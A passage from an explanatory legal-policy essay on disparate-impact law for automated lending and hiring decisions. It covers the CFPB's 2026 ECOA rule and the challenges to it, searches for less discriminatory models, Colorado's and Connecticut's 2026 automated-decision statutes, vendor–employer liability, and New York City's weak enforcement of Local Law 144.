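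The CFPB's main justification is ECOA's wording. The DOJ Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (June 12, 2026) sets out the argument in detail. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a discrimination statute covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of an action, not just the actor's mindset, and if that reading fits the statute's purpose. Title VII and the age statute forbid employers to "otherwise adversely affect" workers because of a protected trait. The Fair Housing Act forbids landlords and sellers to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. ECOA forbids creditors to "discriminate against" applicants but has no similar phrase about results.

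The weak point in this argument is the Fair Housing Act's separate section on mortgage lending. Like ECOA, that section lacks a phrase about results, yet the Supreme Court applied disparate impact to it. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that the Court read the section together with the adjacent one, which has such a phrase, and that ECOA has no comparable section. This is a plausible reading of the decision, but the Court did not say that disparate impact applies to a lending provision only when an adjacent section refers to results.

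Opponents also point out that when Congress expanded ECOA in 1976, committee reports recommended Griggs, the case that established disparate impact in employment, as a guide. NCLC adds that courts and agencies under both parties followed this approach for decades while Congress amended the statute without rejecting it. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that committee reports are not law and that the 1976 amendments only added protected groups. In 2018 the office informally advised the CFPB that reading ECOA to cover disparate impact was reasonable. It now says it was answering a different question, because courts then accepted any reasonable agency reading of an unclear statute.

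The textual argument would probably persuade the current Supreme Court. Consumer Finance Monitor, a blog on financial regulation, says the Court's conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB. But according to the Office of Legal Counsel, no federal appeals court has directly decided the question under the 2015 test. The Ninth Circuit came closest to recognizing disparate impact under ECOA in 1982. Wells Fargo did not contest the point before Donato.

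### The lawsuits against the rule

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued the CFPB in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. They argue in *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026) that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent interpretation. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders test their models for discrimination, so they stand to lose business if lenders stop testing.

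The plaintiffs did not ask the judge, Beryl Howell, to suspend the rule while the case continues. Both sides have agreed to seek a decision without a trial, and the last brief is due on January 12, 2027. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

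Other cases could reach the question first. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld a judgment for a credit union in a disparate impact case. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Sixela Investment Group v. Hope Federal Credit Union* (2026), the Chamber had urged the court to hold that ECOA doesn't allow such claims. A court can reject a disparate impact claim for lack of evidence without deciding whether ECOA allows it.

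Even if Howell strikes down the rule, lenders may not be liable for what they did while it was in force. ECOA protects a lender that acts in good faith in conformity with an official CFPB rule, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. A lender would argue that this protection covers any model it used after July 21, 2026. A borrower could answer that the rule permits neutral practices but doesn't require lenders to adopt a particular model.

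### What agencies enforce and what courts may still hold

An agency can decline to bring a claim without settling whether the claim is valid. The table shows how far agency enforcement has diverged from legal validity for claims based on unequal effects alone.

| Decision | Federal agencies | Private applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Refused job, under Title VII | The EEOC no longer investigates on this basis | Can sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute |
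| Refused mortgage, under the Fair Housing Act | The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate impact regulation | Can sue, under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision |
| Refused student loan, car loan or credit card, under ECOA | The CFPB's rule excludes these claims | Can sue, but must persuade a court that the CFPB is wrong |
| Any of these, under state law | Have no role in enforcing it | Depends on the state, whose attorney general may also sue |

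The Justice Department's June 9 opinion on employment has a weaker legal basis than the credit rule. The opinion attacks how agencies have applied disparate impact, a doctrine Congress expressly adopted, while the CFPB is interpreting a statute that never mentions it. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion could complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep testing their hiring tools.

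In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, replied with *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. They said that disparate-impact liability remains lawful and enforceable, and that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite a statute. They are right that an executive order can't repeal Title VII, but their guidance doesn't bind judges or create new rights.

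The federal dispute may also affect claims under state law. Massachusetts brought its allegations against Earnest under a state consumer protection law, but it based some of them on violations of ECOA. If courts adopt the CFPB's reading, the state could no longer rely on ECOA to challenge a neutral input like the cohort default rate. Massachusetts had also alleged that using the rate was unfair in itself, and that argument could survive. NCLC expects state courts to give the CFPB's view little weight when they interpret their own credit discrimination statutes.

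### How to search for a less discriminatory model

In the final step of a disparate impact case, the court considers whether another practice would serve the lender as well with less harm. The parties can usually only speculate about this when human underwriters made the decisions, but if the lender used a model, an expert can build alternatives and test them on the same applicants.

A lender can fit many models that are about equally accurate but approve different people, for instance by leaving out different inputs. Suppose it compares three of them:

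| | Current model | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Black applicants approved | 42% | 49% | 54% |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Expected defaults among approved borrowers | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.4% |

Model B is a less discriminatory alternative by any definition. Whether Model C also qualifies is debatable. It narrows the gap further, but on 100,000 loans of $10,000 it would lead to 400 more defaults, with losses of up to $4 million.

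Instead of hoping to find such a model by chance, an expert can tell the computer to look for it. If f₀ is the current model, L measures prediction error and G measures the gap between groups, the computer searches for the model f that

minimizes G(f) subject to L(f) ≤ (1 + ε) L(f₀),

where ε is the loss of accuracy that the expert will tolerate, such as 0.01 for 1 percent. The program needs to know or estimate each past applicant's race to calculate G, but the finished model doesn't have to use race to score anyone.

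Amanda Coston, Ashesh Rambachan and Alexandra Chouldechova carried out such a search in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021). Their clearest results are for COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. In data from Florida, its average predicted risk was about 19 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for White ones. The researchers then examined models whose error on the training data was within 1 percent of that of COMPAS. Among those models, the gap ranged from about 12 points higher for Black defendants to about 6 points higher for White defendants. So a large part of the COMPAS gap was not needed to achieve its accuracy. They also tried the method on loan applications at an Australian bank, but the size of the COMPAS result may not carry over to lending.

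### Objections to the search

The researchers' method accounts for the fact that a bank learns whether applicants will repay only if it lends to them. If Model B approves people whom the current model refused, the bank has no repayment data for them and has to estimate whether they would have repaid. That estimate can be badly wrong if past underwriters relied on information that isn't in the records, so a lender may reasonably distrust a model whose advantage depends on such estimates.

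People can also disagree about how much accuracy a lender should give up. Upstart, an online lending company, let the law firm Relman Colfax review its model under an agreement with two advocacy groups. The firm identified a less discriminatory alternative, but according to its final report in 2024, it and Upstart could not agree on whether a model that appeared slightly less accurate was good enough. A measured difference in accuracy may be due to chance, so "equally effective" has no exact meaning until someone decides how large a difference is acceptable.

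A lender that searches through many models for a small approval gap may choose one whose gap looks small only by chance, a problem Emily Black, Talia Gillis and Zara Hall called "d-hacking" in 2024. Suppose 50 models all have a true gap of 10 points, and the test data add independent random errors of about 2 points. The best-looking model will show a gap of about 5.5 points on average, although it is no better than the others. In practice, the errors are similar for models tested on the same applicants, so the measured gap would usually be closer to the true one. A lender can check for the problem by measuring the chosen model's gap again on applicants who weren't used in the search.

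The legal objection is that choosing a model by its effect on racial groups is itself a decision based on race. The Office of Legal Counsel repeats this concern in its opinion on ECOA and also complains about the cost of testing. If a lender switched models after seeing who would get loans, applicants whom only the old model would have approved could bring a claim like the one New Haven lost over its firefighter exam.

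The comparison with New Haven is weaker if the lender chooses between models before using either. The firefighters had studied for a particular exam and already taken it, whereas a loan applicant has no claim to a model the lender never adopted. The lender's position would be stronger still if it dropped an input that predicted repayment poorly for that reason, and weaker if it kept adjusting the model until the groups' approval rates reached a chosen ratio. Measuring approval rates by race carries much less risk than either change, because it doesn't affect anyone's result.

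## Colorado and Connecticut: statutes that say who must answer

Colorado and Connecticut each passed a law in May 2026 that regulates automated decisions directly. Colorado's law covers both hiring and lending, while the relevant part of Connecticut's covers employment. In both states, a company can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by saying it used software. But if a company fails to send a required notice, only the state attorney general can sue it.

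### What Colorado requires

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's law on May 14, 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about jobs, loans, insurance, housing, education, health care and essential government services. It applies if a tool's output "materially influences" the decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result, for instance by scoring or ranking people. The tool doesn't have to be a learned model, so a coded age limit like the one alleged against iTutorGroup would probably count. The law doesn't cover an ordinary spreadsheet that a person has to analyze.

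A deployer must tell people about the tool before using it, though a prominent link near the application form is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to send her:

- a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it
- instructions for requesting the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used
- an explanation of her rights to correct data and ask for a review.

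A person affected by an automated decision can have wrong data corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. They can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained and have the power to override the decision, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply default to the tool's output.

The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output, but the statute doesn't require anyone to tell the applicant those factors. The attorney general's rules may give the applicant more information. The August 2026 draft went well beyond the statute, including on what an employer must tell a rejected applicant, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. Lenders still have to give reasons under Regulation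 B, and can combine the federal and state notices if the combined notice satisfies both laws.

The vendor must give the deployer the information needed for these notices, along with the tool's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. Either company may withhold trade secrets if it says it is withholding something. For three years, both must keep records showing that they complied. The records may include version numbers and change logs, but the statute doesn't expressly require the companies to keep old models in working order or to log every applicant's inputs and score, as Earnest agreed to do in Massachusetts. An expert might therefore know which version rejected someone but be unable to rerun it.

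### What Colorado dropped

The new law replaces a 2024 act that never took effect. That act would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination by their systems. It would also have made deployers run risk-management programs, assess each system's impact and tell people the principal reasons for a refusal. The law firm Davis Polk lists the duty of care, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments among the parts legislators removed.

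The duty of care was close to what Ayres and Balkin recommend as a substitute for intent. Under the new law, a company that sends accurate notices and offers the required corrections and reviews has no separate duty to test its model for bias.

Businesses had criticized the 2024 act's risk-management and assessment requirements as too broad, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, about two months before the act's start date. Attorney General Phil Weiser had confirmed that he would not enforce it while the replacement was pending, and a Trump administration order against state AI laws added to the uncertainty, according to Lowenstein Sandler.

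Colorado's replacement statute applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, and the attorney general must adopt rules on the notices, corrections and reviews by that date. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a pending challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the statute. The date had not changed by November 20, when *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) described companies' obligations.

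Businesses and consumer groups have asked for opposite changes to those rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce requested at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear and a narrower test for when a tool materially influences a decision (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). EPIC, a privacy group, and two other organizations urged stronger rules.

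### Connecticut's rule that software is no defense

Connecticut enacted the General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) on May 27, according to the law firm Hunton. Since October 1, under the act, an employer's use of an automated tool "shall not be a defense" to a complaint of employment discrimination. Colorado has a similar rule that also covers lenders and other deployers.

An employer that argued as Air Canada did about its chatbot would therefore lose, but it would probably have lost without the rule. The rule does less for an applicant who alleges intentional discrimination by a learned model. Connecticut's statute still forbids refusing to hire someone "because of" age, so she has to prove that age was the reason. An employer that says nobody knew what the model had learned is disputing her proof, not using the software as an excuse. A court could read the new rule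 more broadly, but the wording doesn't clearly require it to.

Connecticut also lets the court or the state's human rights commission consider evidence of anti-bias testing, including the quality, scope and date of the tests, the results, and how the employer responded to them. Because the statute uses the word "may", they decide how much weight to give this evidence, and testing doesn't guarantee protection. Employers also have no duty to test.

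This evidence can help or hurt an employer. Suppose the insurer in the earlier example tested its model before using it, found that older applicants passed at 70 percent of the younger group's rate, and removed the input responsible. That would suggest it had tried to avoid discrimination. If it found the same gap and changed nothing, the applicant's lawyer would want the jury to see the report. An employer that never tests has no such report to worry about, but it also has nothing to show that it took care.

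The notice requirements start later and apply to employers that deploy a tool on or after October 1, 2027. These employers must give each applicant a written notice before the decision. The notice must include the tool's name and purpose, the kinds and sources of personal data it will use, and how it will assess that data. Employers must also disclose when an applicant is interacting with such a tool, unless this is obvious. The act defines "deploy" as putting a tool into use, so an employer might argue that a tool it introduced in September 2027 is exempt.

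### One applicant in two states

Suppose the 52-year-old claims handler applies to the insurer in Colorado in February 2027. Another woman with the same record applies to the insurer's Connecticut office in November 2027, soon after that office starts using the model. Both score 0.41, below the cut-off of 0.50. Colorado largely leaves insurers' decisions about customers to separate insurance rules, but its new law expressly covers their hiring.

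| | Colorado | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | The insurer posts or links to a notice that it uses a tool | The insurer, or the vendor if it took over the duty, sends a written notice about the tool and the data |
| After the refusal | The insurer describes the decision and the tool's role within 30 days | The new act requires nothing further |
| Wrong data | She can have the insurer correct it | The new act gives her no right to correct it |
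| Human review | She can ask for it, if commercially reasonable | The new act gives her no right to it |
| Why she scored 0.41 | The statute doesn't require an explanation | The act doesn't require one |
| A missing notice | Only the attorney general can sue | Only the attorney general can sue |
| Discrimination | She can sue under existing law | She can sue under existing law |

If the insurer's records listed the Colorado applicant's 14-month gap as 41 months, she could have the figure corrected. The statute doesn't say the insurer must then recalculate her score, so she should also ask for a review.

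Whether the insurer has to grant a review may depend on how many people ask for one. In the earlier example, the model refused 1,490 of 2,000 applicants. If all of them asked and each review took 15 minutes, one person would need about 372 hours, or more than nine working weeks. If one in ten asked, the reviews would take about 37 hours, and the insurer would have trouble arguing that this was commercially unreasonable. It might still fill the job before the reviews were finished, because the statute doesn't require it to hold the job open.

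Before suing for age discrimination under state law, either woman would have to file a complaint with the state's civil rights agency, generally within 300 days. The Colorado applicant can't sue over a missing notice, but receiving one could help her case. Workday says there is no evidence that its software scored most of the 15,000 people who joined the case against it. The Colorado applicant would have a letter in which the employer admits that a tool materially influenced its decision to reject her, and she could find out the tool's name and version. The Connecticut applicant would know that the insurer used the tool, but not whether her score was the reason she was rejected.

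Neither would learn the pass rates by age needed for a disparate impact claim. Connecticut already generally bars employers from asking for age or graduation dates on an initial application, which makes age discrimination harder both to commit and to measure.

California's new law, SB 947, covers firing and discipline but not hiring, so it wouldn't help a rejected applicant. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed its predecessor, the first "No Robo Bosses Act", in October 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reported. He signed SB 947 a year later with a group of AI worker-protection laws, which ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reported on September 30. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to fire or discipline a worker, and if it relies primarily on one, a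 person must corroborate the result with other information, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026). The worker must also receive a written notice and the name of someone who can explain the decision.

### Dividing the fault between vendor and employer

Judge Lin had to decide whether Workday could be its customers' "agent" because the federal statutes don't mention software vendors. Colorado's law does, and provides that a developer or deployer "may be held liable" under state discrimination law for a decision that a tool materially influenced. But it creates no new right to sue, so a vendor could argue that an applicant must first show that the state's older discrimination statute covers vendors. The applicant could answer that the older statute already forbids anyone from aiding or abetting an employer's discrimination.

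If both companies are liable, the court divides the fault between them. Suppose the claims handler wins $100,000. The court finds the vendor 60 percent at fault for training the model on the choices of biased recruiters, and the insurer 40 percent at fault for never comparing pass rates. The vendor owes $60,000 and the insurer $40,000. The law doesn't give her a new right to collect the whole amount from either company. Unless she already has that right under existing law, she could lose $60,000 if the vendor went bankrupt.

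A vendor is liable under this part of the law only if the employer used the tool in a way the vendor intended, advertised or agreed to. If a recruiter pasted résumés into a general chatbot whose maker prohibited its use in hiring and had never offered it for that purpose, the employer alone would probably be liable.

### Contracts that move the cost back

Vendors and employers can agree in advance who will pay for a lawsuit through an indemnity clause, in which one company promises to cover the other's losses. If the insurer had promised to cover all claims arising from the software, it would pay its own $40,000 and reimburse the vendor's $60,000. The applicant would receive the same amount, but the vendor would have less reason to fix the model. A large employer with more bargaining power might get the opposite clause, leaving the vendor to pay for the employer's failure to check the model's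 results.

The Colorado General Assembly voided these clauses if they protect a company from damages for its own part in violating the state's discrimination laws. In the example, the vendor would have to pay its $60,000 itself, whatever the contract said. Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to review their AI contracts immediately.

Vendors and employers can get around the limit in several ways. A vendor that has supplied the required documentation can still make the employer cover the cost of a use the vendor never intended. Either company can buy insurance. The vendor can also charge more for its software, though a higher price doesn't penalize the vendor for a bad model the way paying a share of the damages does.

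The limit also applies only to Colorado discrimination law, so a clause covering federal claims may still be enforceable. The Supreme Court held in 1981 that an employer liable under Title VII has no federal right to make another wrongdoer contribute, so contracts are an obvious way to share the cost. Courts don't always enforce such contracts. In 2010 the Fourth Circuit refused to let an apartment developer pass its liability under federal disability access rules to its architect, because that would have weakened the developer's incentive to comply.

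Connecticut's employment provisions do not limit indemnity clauses. They also let a vendor take over the employer's notice duties if a binding contract specifies which duties the vendor assumes. That may be sensible, since the vendor knows more about the tool, but the applicant could receive a notice from a company she had never heard of.

### Why New York City found so few violations

Unlike Colorado and Connecticut, New York City requires employers that use certain hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools every year and to publish the results. The city began enforcing this requirement, under Local Law 144, in July 2023. The audit compares selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity, but not age, so it wouldn't have detected the gap in the insurer's model. An employer can avoid the law by giving a tool's output no more weight than other criteria and not using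 it to overrule a human judgment.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but it relies mostly on complaints. In December 2025 the State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When state auditors called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

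The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, on matters such as the independence of the companies' auditors and the data they used. The sample would not have included an employer that used a tool and published nothing, and that employer's applicants might not have known there was anything to report.

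The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better complaint handling and more technical help. But it declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violators without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found.

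Colorado's notices may produce more complaints, because people will learn after a refusal that a tool influenced it. But people who don't know they should have received a notice can't report that it's missing. The attorney general also has limited resources. Legislators budgeted $46,190 for the law in the 2026–27 fiscal year, enough for about 40 percent of one full-time employee, although the office can use its other staff. According to Crenshaw, the office plans to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

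Companies in both states may also get time to correct violations. Until 2030, Colorado must usually give a company 60 days to correct a fixable violation, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. Connecticut's attorney general may offer 60 days for violations through the end of 2027, only three months after the notices begin. Colorado's attorney general must report to legislators in January 2028 and January 2029 on how many cases the office has filed and how many companies missed the correction deadline.
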